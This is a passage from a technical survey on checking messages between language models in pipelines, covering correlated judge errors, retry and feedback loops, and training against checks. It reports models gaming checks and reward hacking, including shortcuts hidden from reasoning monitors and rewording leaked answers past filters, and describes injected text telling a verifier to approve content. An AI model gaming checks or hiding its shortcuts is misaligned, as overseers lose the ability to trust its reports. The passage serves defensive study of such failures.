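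Larger panels have the same limit. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking a citation. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

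Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth no more on a different kind of test, where models had to pick the better response.

Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three top verifiers overlap by 16% for reports and 21% for coding records, which they call surprisingly low. The verifiers differ, but if overlap means the share of all errors by either model that both made, it is still roughly three to four times what chance would predict. These models make so few errors that independent mistakes would overlap by only about 4% and 7%.

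Choosing a checker from another vendor does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 across vendors and 0.40 within the same vendor. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

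Better ways of combining votes help somewhat. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) improved on majority voting by giving less weight to models that behave alike. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a cascade, which usually accepts a cheap checker's confident verdicts and sends only the doubtful ones to a better model. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes and found that the language models repeated them in 96% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 50%. Cascades that started with Jev often matched the best language model at less than half the cost, but when the fallback was a cheaper-tier model, they beat the best single checker by at most 2.7 points of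 accuracy.

A second checker adds more if it works from different evidence than the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels that judge factual claims without sources. When a panel's members seem likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claims the panel accepted against documents. In the bridge pipeline, adding a code test that looks for the year in the passage is more useful than adding a second verifier with the same prompt as the first.

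### Is verifying easier than generating?

Using one model to check another makes most sense when checking is easier than answering, as it clearly is for some problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check the result is trivial. Similarly, an answerer may search many pages for the year a place opened, while a verifier only has to read the sentence that states it.

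The advantage is less reliable when a solution doesn't come with such proof. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's solutions. Verifiers recognized correct solutions more often on easy problems, and they caught fewer errors when the solutions came from stronger models. On the hardest and easiest problems, a strong verifier sometimes helped no more than a weak one. These models are now old, but the finding about stronger models is a concern for anyone upgrading the components of a pipeline. A better decomposer makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are probably harder to detect.

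*The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models are better at verifying a fact than at producing it only within a certain range of exposure to that fact in training. This makes sense because a model that has never encountered the Genoa bridge's opening year has no basis for judging a proposed one, while a model that knows the year well can state it. A checker given a passage can read the fact instead of recalling it, which is a good reason to require a passage in every reply.

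Writing the contract is also a form of generation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that verification is easy only once someone has specified what counts as acceptable, and that models which judge well can still leave things out when they write the specification. A model could reliably spot an opening year in a sub-question and still fail to list "thirty years later" among the things to forbid, and every later check would then have the same gap.

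A verifier can also be accurate and still check the wrong thing. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a verifier judged all 42 isolated test cases correctly but failed in a full system. The model under test had split the task into the wrong sub-problems, so the verifier approved correct work on the wrong questions. In other failures, the verifier never received the final answer, or the model under test had written the condition being checked. The surrounding program should therefore choose what the verifier reads and supply the contract.

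### Messages that address the checker

A message may contain text meant for the checker. A web page could include a sentence telling any reviewer to mark the page's contents as supported, and an answerer could copy that sentence into the passage field. This can also happen without an attacker, such as when a decomposer adds that it has already made sure its sub-question reveals nothing. A verifier receives the contract and the message as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow the instruction or treat the assurance as evidence.

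The standard defense is to pass data separately from instructions. The contract goes into the verifier's instructions, and the message goes into a marked field, with a warning that everything in the field is material to judge. The program should encode the message so that it can't close the field early. Rao and Callison-Burch use a suitable layout for their requests to decision models, with the questions in one part, the record to judge in another, and a fixed list of permitted answers. They chose it for judging quality and didn't test it against attacks.

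Separating the fields in the request doesn't fully separate them inside the model, and labeling untrusted text was unreliable when Weng and colleagues tried it. The program should therefore limit what a misled verifier can do by giving it no tools and accepting only an exact verdict. It can also withhold text the verifier doesn't need, such as the decomposer's comments on its own work. A classifier guard has no written instructions to override, but unusual text can still shift its score.

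Self-assessment can't keep the two apart in this way, because its instruction comes at the end of the conversation being assessed. Earlier text in that conversation could be written to influence the assessment. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as an additional layer alongside other classifiers, which is a sensible role for it.

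## What should happen when a message fails its check?

When a message fails its check, the program can block it, retry, repair it, pass it on with a warning or hand it to a person. A few retries usually recover most of the lost messages. But every retry also gives a bad message another chance to pass, and telling a model why the check rejected its draft can make the accepted messages less reliable.

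### What each response assumes

| Response | What it assumes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The check is right, and a missing message does less harm than a bad one | A single false alarm leaves the user without an answer |
| Retry | The fault was bad luck, so another draft will probably be better | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Repair | The fault is in one part of the message and the rest is sound | Cutting the premise from a leaky sub-question leaves "Which is older?", which still doesn't ask about one bridge |
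| Pass with a warning | The fault is tolerable, and the next component will take the warning into account | A later summary drops the warning |
| Hand to a person | Someone has the time and the evidence to judge | The person approves the message without reading it |

Some failures have a cause outside the message. If the checker times out, it gives no verdict, so the program should rerun the check rather than the component. If a sub-question names the wrong bridge, the answerer will fail however often it retries, so the program has to go back to the decomposer. If no document gives the opening year, the program should accept "not found" and stop retrying.

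Retrying also assumes that the failed attempt had no effects. A program can discard a draft email but not one it has already sent.

### Assert and Suggest

DSPy is an open-source framework for building pipelines of model calls in Python. Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, added two commands to it, Assert and Suggest. Each takes a condition e and an error message m. If R is the maximum number of retries and r the number so far, they work as follows:

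1. The program evaluates e. If it is true, the program resets r to 0 and moves on.
2. If e is false and r < R, the program adds the failed output and m to the prompt, increases r by one and calls the model again.
3. If e is false and r has reached R, Assert halts the pipeline with an error. Suggest logs m as a warning, resets r and continues with the failed output.

In DSPy, Assert suits hard constraints and Suggest suits soft ones. By default, DSPy retried a failing component twice, so the component had three attempts in total. A programmer could also name an earlier component for DSPy to go back to.

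Singhvi and colleagues tested retries with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 500 test questions for each task:

| Measure | No retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes in valid JSON | 37.6% | 98.8% |
| Quizzes valid overall | 30.5% | 70.5% |
| Suggestions passed on multi-step questions | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Correct answers to those questions | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Tweets without a hashtag | 19.8% | 67.6% |
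| Tweets faithful to their sources | 79.0% | 70.4% |

The JSON result is now mainly of historical interest because constrained decoding prevents most such errors. Even at the time, adding worked examples to the prompt produced valid JSON every time without retries. The results for multi-step questions are more relevant today. The model met the constraints far more often, but its answers improved by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

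The tweets became less faithful, and their overall quality hardly changed (30.5% to 30.6%). Singhvi and colleagues attribute this to conflicting suggestions, where fixing one fault undoes the fix for another. A program should therefore rerun every check after each retry, including those the previous draft passed.

According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the modules BestOfN and Refine replaced the Assert and Suggest commands in version 2.6. Each module runs a component up to N times, scores every attempt with a function the programmer supplies, and returns the first attempt that reaches a threshold. After a failed attempt, Refine also has a model write advice, which it adds to the next prompt.

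If no attempt reaches the threshold, both modules return the highest-scoring attempt. DSPy's published code for Refine does this without raising an error or a warning. With a yes-or-no check, every failed attempt scores 0 and the code keeps the first one, so the next component receives a draft that the check rejected. A programmer who wants the old behavior of Assert has to test the returned message again and halt the pipeline if it fails.

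### What retrying does to errors

Suppose that 60% of a component's drafts are good, and that its check rejects 5% of the good drafts and accepts 10% of the bad ones. If the program blocks every draft that fails the check, then out of 100 requests it delivers 57 good messages and 4 bad ones, and delivers nothing for the other 39.

If the program instead retries until a message passes, it delivers 6.6 bad messages per 100 requests. The share of bad messages among those accepted is 6.6% (4/61) with or without retries, because every new draft has the same odds. Retrying delivers more messages, including 93.4 good ones instead of 57, which is a good trade for most purposes.

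This assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that half are easy and produce good drafts 90% of the time, while half are hard and produce them 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, so a single try gives the same result as before. But most rejected drafts now come from hard requests, so retries produce good drafts less often than the first round did.

| Tries allowed | Equally hard: good | Equally hard: bad | Mixed: good | Mixed: bad |
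|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 5.6 | 72.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 6.2 | 78.7 | 7.8 |
| No limit | 93.4 | 6.6 | 89.6 | 10.4 |

*Messages delivered per 100 requests.*

In the mixed case, 6.6% of the messages accepted on the first try are bad, compared with 13% on the second try and 18% on the third. This increase is the main reason to cap retries, since at some point the extra good messages no longer outweigh the extra bad ones.

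Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied resampling on programs that models wrote and unit tests checked. The tests covered only part of what each program had to do. Resampling can't reduce the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much compute a team uses. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10.

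*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of mathematics with grading by hand. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two grading methods.

Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a check's error rates whenever the model that writes the messages changes.

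### Telling the model why its draft failed

Telling the model why its message failed changes the distribution that the retry samples from, which a plain retry doesn't do. Ideally, the model then removes the fault, but it may instead produce a version of the fault that the check doesn't detect.

Suppose a code test rejects "Given that the Genoa bridge opened in 1967, which is older?" with the reason "contains digits". The decomposer can comply by writing "Given that the Genoa bridge opened thirty years later, which is older?" The new sub-question passes the test but leaks just as much information.

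Feedback can make accepted messages worse even when it improves drafts on average. Suppose a check accepts 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If 60% of drafts are good without feedback, 6.6% of accepted messages are bad. If feedback raises the share of good drafts to 80% and the check performs as before, that figure falls to 2.6%. But if the remaining faults are harder to detect and the check accepts 30% of bad drafts, it rises to 7.3%.

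*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes the general problem that a verifier can be reliable on isolated messages and still accumulate false acceptances once the model adapts to its feedback. The paper proposes statistical stopping rules to control the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested such a loop with six models on 696 questions about medical images. A verifier judged each answer, and its verdict and explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt. By the fifth turn, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 75.9–98.5% of the runs that began with one, depending on the model.

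Final accuracy fell below its starting point for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points. This can only happen if the loop turns some correct answers into wrong ones, so rejecting a good draft can produce a wrong answer as well as waste a call. The paper describes the experiment as a stress test on two datasets and doesn't claim that every feedback loop lowers accuracy.

The explanation can also contradict the verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples where a verifier correctly marked a solution as wrong, but its feedback ended with "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." A model that receives this feedback may leave the wrong solution unchanged.

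Systems differ in how much they reveal about the check. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* explains that in Refine, the model that writes the advice receives the scoring function's source code. If that function detects numbers only by looking for digits, the advice could be to spell them out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by contrast, keeps separate conversation histories for the answering model and the verifier. This makes it harder for the answering model to tailor its replies to the verifier, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

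A sensible compromise is to return the clause that the message broke, such as "must not presuppose which bridge is older", and the words that broke it, but not how the check works. A sender that complies with the clause fixes the actual fault. In a leak check, the reason for rejection can also give away the answer, so it should go only to the decomposer and never into the answerer's context.

### SAGE's repair loop

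SAGE, the system that translates mathematics problems into Lean, has a repair loop that illustrates the difference between passing a check and being right. Hirtz and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. The Lean compiler tests the draft, and a rating model, the gate, scores it on seven scales, such as whether conditions are missing or wrong. All seven scores must meet their thresholds.
2. The gate also proposes a corrected draft, and the program compiles that too.
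3. If the original draft fails either test, a corrector model receives the first five compiler errors, the gate's scores and reasons, the proposed correction and a log of earlier failed attempts. The log is there to stop the model from alternating between two bad fixes.
4. The corrector writes a new draft and the loop repeats, for up to five rounds on the problems below.

The next table gives the results for the single-call translator on 300 problems with worked solutions supplied. The last two columns count only drafts that also compile.

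| Feedback | Compiles | Passes SAGE's gate | Passes an independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Compiler only | 96.0% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Compiler and gate | 97.3% | 96.3% | 76.3% |

Compiler feedback raised the gate's and the judge's pass rates by similar amounts. Adding the gate's feedback raised the gate's pass rate by 23 points but the judge's by only 2 points, or six problems, which could be chance. At least a fifth of the final drafts passed the gate but failed the judge.

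The gate did reasonably well in separate tests. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.1% of 45 drafts, which the researchers had weighted towards hard cases. On two public benchmarks, ConsistencyCheck and ProofNetVerif, it was right 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 25% of the unfaithful statements in ConsistencyCheck and 8% of those in ProofNetVerif. But no model had revised those statements in response to the gate's feedback.

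Extra tries, rather than the feedback, could explain much of the gap. If the gate accepts a wrong draft 25% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five wrong drafts passes. Hirtz and colleagues didn't test a loop that withheld the gate's reasons, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. The gate also ran on the same model that wrote the drafts, so both probably tended to miss the same errors.

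Even if the independent judge had a 95% chance of approving a good draft each time, only 81% of good drafts would get the required four approvals out of four (again assuming its decisions are independent of each other). The judge's bias towards filled-in answers matters less here, because the worked solutions supplied the answers.

Still, the judge's score could go higher than 76.3%. When the researchers ran the four-stage version of SAGE on a newer model, the judge's pass rate rose from 77.3% to 85.7%, while the gate's rose only from 93.7% to 95.7%. The gate's score was already too close to its maximum to show most of the improvement.

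The gate's feedback helped more on problems without worked solutions, where it raised the judge's pass rate for the four-stage version from 42.7% to 50.3%. A semantic repair loop can therefore be worthwhile, but the pass rate of its own check is poor evidence of how much the loop helps.

### Keeping the loop honest

To choose a cap, an engineer can record which try produced each accepted message, have people label a sample, and find the point where too many accepted messages are bad. In the mixed example above, a team that tolerates 15% bad messages would stop after two tries. A cap also limits token use. On problems without worked solutions, SAGE averaged only 1.5 repair rounds, but those rounds used 71% of its tokens.

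When the tries run out, the response should depend on whether the broken clause is soft or hard. A message that breaks a soft clause can go ahead with a warning, preferably in a separate field that code copies at each handoff. If the message breaks a hard clause, the program should block it or hand it to a person. In the mixed example, three tries leave about 14 of 100 requests without a message that passes. Nearly all of these are difficult requests, so the person spends time where it is most useful. Involving a person before an irreversible action, such as a payment, is safer than relying on repeated tries.

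A second check should stay outside the retry loop. It tests accepted messages, or a sample of them, and its verdicts never go back to the model that wrote them. If a message fails this check, the program should block or escalate it. Retrying until the message passes would make the second check part of the loop, as would using its verdicts to tune prompts or train a model. In SAGE, the pass rates of the gate and the judge were one point apart before the gate's feedback entered the loop and 20 points apart afterwards. Judged by the gate's pass rate alone, the system would have looked nearly perfect.

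The program should also log every rejected draft with its attempt number and the reason it failed. BestOfN and Refine keep only the trace of the winning attempt, so a message that passed on the fifth try looks the same as one that passed on the first. Rejected drafts help engineers find false alarms and can improve prompts. When Singhvi and colleagues added failed drafts and their corrections to the prompt as examples, 73.0% of tweets passed the test for being engaging without retries, compared with 2.0% with ordinary examples and 32.2% with no examples.

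The log also shows how a message passed its check. If the last rejected sub-question contained "1967" and the accepted one replaces it with "thirty years later", the decomposer has reworded the leaked information without removing it, and the check needs fixing.

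## What happens when models are optimized against the check?

When developers optimize a model against a check, the model passes more often, but its messages may still break the contract just as much. Three sets of experiments from October 2026 had different results. In one, a penalty roughly halved violations. In another, a penalty became useless as a check within 240 training steps. In the third, pressure on a model's written reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less often while it apparently took more of them. The results depended largely on what was checked and whether the model still benefited from breaking the rule.

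### Why selection separates a check from its contract

A check is a proxy, meaning a measurement that usually but not always agrees with what the engineer wants. Optimization pressure is any process that favors outputs that pass the check, including messages that break the contract in ways the check misses.

Retrying until a message passes optimizes slightly against the check. Best-of-n sampling, in which a component writes n drafts and the program keeps the one the check scores highest, usually optimizes more. The standard measure of how far this selection moves the output from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over all kept messages, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each message.

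For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the ranking alone. Let u be the share of the model's drafts that score below a given draft. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n drafts, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes a draft at rank u that many times as likely. The divergence is therefore:

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Tied scores reduce the divergence, so the formula gives an upper limit. For n = 16, that limit is 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, best-of-16 can make a message at most 16 times as likely as it was before selection.

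Even that can be too much if the check has a blind spot. Suppose 1% of a decomposer's sub-questions have a fault that the check mistakenly scores above every sound sub-question:

| Drafts per message | Divergence, at most (nats) | Kept messages with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

The sound sub-questions that the program keeps also improve as n grows, so average quality can rise at first and fall later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one reward model, a model that scores outputs, as a stand-in for human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized against an imitation, the score from the original model rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the change in that score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square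 root of the divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β it is lower than with no selection.

A pass-or-fail check puts less optimization pressure on the model than a score does, because it doesn't rank the messages that pass. Retrying until a draft passes makes each passing message 1/(pass rate) times as likely, which is only about 1.6 times if 61% of drafts pass.

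### Sampling, prompt tuning and reinforcement learning

Sampling is the weakest common form of optimization pressure because it only selects from what the model already writes and doesn't change the model.

Prompt tuning has a lasting effect. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied GEPA, which improves a system prompt in rounds. In each round, one model does a batch of tasks with the current prompt, then a second model reads the results and their scores and proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt as a candidate if it raises the average score on the same tasks.

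Researchers tested GEPA, which tunes prompts, on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model had to build a chain of words and list every possible weakness in it. The grader also read that list, so reporting weaknesses honestly lowered the score. Tuned prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating strategy in plain language. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks mentioned their strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model deleted the instructions that encouraged cheating from the tuned prompts, cheating fell and work quality rose.

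The comparison somewhat favors prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose cheats simple enough to need no written reasoning, and in most runs they told GEPA to look for cheats. They also told the deleting model which cheat to remove. Still, a tuned prompt is short enough for an engineer to read before using it. If the decomposer's new prompt includes an instruction to add helpful dates, the score used for tuning probably rewards leaks.

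Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which nobody can read or edit in this way. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, it also needed roughly 20–160 times as many calls to the model doing the tasks. A common version maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence from the original model. The best possible result gives each message this probability:

P_new(message) ∝ P_old(message) × exp(score ÷ β)

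With β = 0.1, training can raise the probability of a message that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training rarely gets that far, but it can shift the probabilities much more than best-of-16 can. A fault that occurs once in a million drafts would almost never affect a sampling loop, but training could make it common if the model came across it and the check rewarded it.

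### A tutor that must not give the answer

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) is the clearest test of training against answer leakage. The researchers trained tutors called Eduardo to improve a simulated student's ability to solve mathematics problems without giving away the solution. The student was a small Llama model, which stayed frozen during training.

An earlier system, TutorRL, tested the student on the tutored problem with the tutor's messages still visible. A tutor could therefore earn the full reward by stating the answer, and a separate penalty had to counteract this. Macina and colleagues changed the test instead:

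1. Before any tutoring, the student attempts a variant of the problem 16 times. The variant has new numbers or a new story but the same solution method.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns.
3. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder such as "(hidden)". The student's own messages stay.
4. The student attempts the variant another 16 times with only this masked record to help.

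The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If the student gets worse, the reward is simply the difference between the two scores. The reward also includes a discount for long outputs.

Before any reward is given, a judge model reads the dialog and rejects it if the tutor says something false or gives away the solution, either by stating it or by leaving the student only trivial work. A question that reveals the answer also counts as giving away the solution. A rejected dialog gets a fixed penalty, however much the student improved.

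Macina and colleagues removed one part at a time from the recipe for their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Version | Learning gain | Dialogs that hand over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| No masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's message to a real teacher's. The 13% figure is unreliable because 40% of the dialogs in that version were cut off.

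The learning gains are nearly identical, so the reward couldn't distinguish the tutor that gave away 61% of solutions from the one that gave away 31%. The masked test removed the benefit of giving away solutions but did not penalize it. According to the paper, a model does not unlearn a behavior that carries no penalty, and the gates added one.

These results come from one run of each version, with one random seed, one model size and one checkpoint. The 30-point difference between the versions with and without gates is probably real, but its size could easily change with another seed.

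Even with the gates, 31% is a high rate for a contract that forbids handover. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, handed over the solution in 9% of dialogs, the same as before training. Two Gemini models did so in 5–7%. These figures come from a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, than the one used in training, so they are more trustworthy than the training judge's own rejection rate.

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang et al., 2026) reports only that weaker kind of evidence for a similar gate. Its tutor for medical students gets a large penalty if a judge finds a critical safety failure or a malformed reply. The gate rejected 8–12% of attempts early in training and fewer than 2% later. The paper concludes that the model learned the boundaries. This is plausible for malformed replies, which are easy to recognize. For medical safety, however, the rejection rate would also fall if the remaining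 failures had become harder for the judge to detect.

Training can also remove good behavior that the reward doesn't measure. The trained Eduardo tutor stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefit would have come on later problems that the test didn't include. Requests for justification rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, although the reward didn't measure them either. A team that trains a decomposer should compare whole messages from before and after training, including features that no clause covers.

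Masking could also be used in the bridge pipeline. During training, the program could hide the sub-questions from the writer and pass on only the original question and the passages the answerers found. A premise such as "thirty years later" would then reach the writer only if a passage supported it. The program would still need a gate on the sub-questions because, as with the tutor, masking would remove the reward for leaking but would not penalize it.

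### A penalty for cheating on code

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, compared checks that read different evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems and rewarded it for passing visible tests. Their prompt permitted shortcuts, such as writing the expected outputs into the program instead of solving the problem. Each check produced a score ψ between 0 and 1 for how likely a solution was to contain a shortcut, and the reward was:

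reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions used shortcuts.

Jiang and colleagues used the AUC to measure whether a check still works. The AUC is the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen clean solution. A perfect check has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

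One check was based only on which words appeared in the files. When it supplied the penalty, its AUC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, meaning it usually scored honest solutions as more suspicious than shortcuts. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, and shortcuts made up 46% of passing solutions in training. Each step used eight attempts, so the drop in AUC took fewer than 2,000 attempts.

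The study's main check reads the model's internal activations while it writes the code. With λ at 2 or 10, this penalty reduced the share of shortcuts among passing solutions to 1–5%. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model didn't avoid the penalty simply by failing more often. With λ = 10, the share of shortcuts stayed below 1% in longer runs of up to 360 steps. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the share was 4% across a 120-step run and zero at the last step.

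Checks on a model's output can also keep working during training. A penalty based on 22 features of the finished code and tests held for 240 steps, with 1.2% shortcuts and an AUC of 0.98. A penalty based on only the 7 features that concern literal inputs and outputs left 10.5% shortcuts after 120 steps. The checks that held measured something closer to the shortcut itself, whereas a model can change the words around a shortcut without changing what the program does. This is encouraging for teams that use hosted models and can't read their activations.

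The weight of the penalty also mattered, because a violation that the check detects can still get more reward than an honest failure if the penalty is too small. A shortcut that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 − λψ, where λ is the penalty weight and ψ is the check's score. An honest failure with a score near zero gets about 0. If the check gives the shortcut a score of 0.9, its reward is 0.55 with λ = 0.5, 0.1 with λ = 1, and −0.8 with λ = 2, so only the largest of these weights makes the shortcut worse than honest failure. After 120 steps with the internal-state penalty, the shortcut rate was 81% with λ = 0.5 and 30% with λ = 1.

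The labels used to train a check matter too. When Jiang and colleagues trained checks only on shortcuts that had succeeded, the checks often gave failed shortcuts lower scores than honest work. For the same reason, an engineer training a guard for sub-questions should label every leak as a violation, even if the answerer ignored it.

All these runs were short. The shortcuts were common only because the prompt invited them. Under a neutral prompt, they appeared in 0.9% of attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn that longer training or stronger models might weaken the internal-state check too, and they didn't test deliberate attacks on it.

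### Pressure on written reasoning

Google analyzed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training also acts on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model trained this way can do better by not writing about shortcuts, even if it takes just as many.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

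If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Counting the terms would have shown a large improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common and harder to find.

The run wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. However, two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

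Penalizing violations of a message contract is more likely to work when the message itself does the harm. If a sub-question contains no hint of the answer, the answerer can't copy one from it, whatever the decomposer's reasoning was, so a penalty on hints can work if the check is good. A shortcut does the same damage whether or not the model mentions it, so a penalty on mentioning shortcuts can remove every mention and leave the behavior unchanged. For the same reason, penalizing every admission would be a poor way to enforce a contract that requires components to report their own mistakes, since they could stop reporting mistakes and still make them.

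### When the wording itself drifts

Training can also change the language of the messages being checked. If developers train the decomposer and the answerer together and reward them only for correct final answers, nothing keeps the messages between them in ordinary English. A verifier that can interpret only ordinary English may then misread them.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this kind of change in a single model's written reasoning. They define language drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove three results:

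- Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers sets no limit on drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example texts, does set a limit, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language.
- Any limit on drift also limits the highest reward the model can reach.

The third result doesn't prove that making messages readable must reduce accuracy, because the divergence becomes very large whenever the model almost never writes something that people sometimes write. A model that explained everything in clear English and was always certain of the right answer would count as drifting, because people are sometimes wrong. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone could account for the divergence, and that practical tasks may need very little drift.

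Their experiments are more worrying for pipelines. Models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning when the task was new to them. Separate runs that started from the same model and data developed different wording, so a verifier from one run may interpret messages from another less reliably. Sullivan and Koller also cite older work in which word meanings shifted when small models trained together on communication games. A pipeline with certified vocabulary would need to repeat its tests during any joint training.

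A possible remedy is to train the model with a partner that doesn't change. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs a "senior" model under training with a frozen, usually weaker "junior", and the two write each solution together. At every possible switching point, such as the end of a word or sentence, a coin toss determines which model writes next. The senior learns only from solutions that end correctly, so training favors text that the junior can continue.

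West and colleagues tested this on school mathematics with versions of Llama 2. The senior, a specialist, wrote its calculations in double angle brackets, which the junior didn't use. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's solutions with these brackets fell from 99% to 0%. The senior also adopted the junior's language when the two started in different languages.

The senior stayed more accurate than the junior when working alone, but it could still have lost some accuracy, because it started at 39% on the test problems, compared with at most 24% for the junior. These models are old and weak, and a notation is much easier to drop than a subtle change of meaning.

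Tandem training in the bridge pipeline could have an ordinary frozen model take over as the answerer at random points. This would reward the decomposer for writing sub-questions that an outsider can understand. But it wouldn't discourage leaks, since a weak answerer benefits even more than a strong one from finding the answer in the question. Tandem training can keep messages readable so that a leak check still works, but it can't replace the check.

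### Comparing the remedies

Removing the incentive is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on catching each violation, but the results for Eduardo suggest that it isn't enough alone. With a test on a new problem and the mask but no gates, the tutor handed over 61% of solutions. With the gates and the mask but a test on the original problem, it handed over 47%. With all three, it handed over 31%, so the gates apparently worked better when the reward didn't encourage the tutor to hand over solutions.

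Structural limits are the most secure where they apply, because constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens however training changes the weights. But training can still change what the model says with the tokens that are allowed. SAGE reduced leaked answers to 1% by using separate stages, but it did not train those stages, so it is unclear whether the rate would stay low under optimization.

A held-out check scores finished versions of a model without contributing to the reward, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for Eduardo. It can show that the training judge has become too lenient, but it becomes less useful for this each time a team uses it to choose between versions. If the team trains 16 versions and ships the one with the best held-out score, it is doing best-of-16 sampling over models, and the winning score probably overstates that version's quality.

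A check stays useful longest if it never influences training, prompts or the choice of a version. The internal-state check had played no part in the word-based run in *HackTrace*, and it flagged 96% of the shortcuts when the word-based check was missing nearly all of them. The internal-state check also used different evidence, so it didn't share the word-based check's blind spot.

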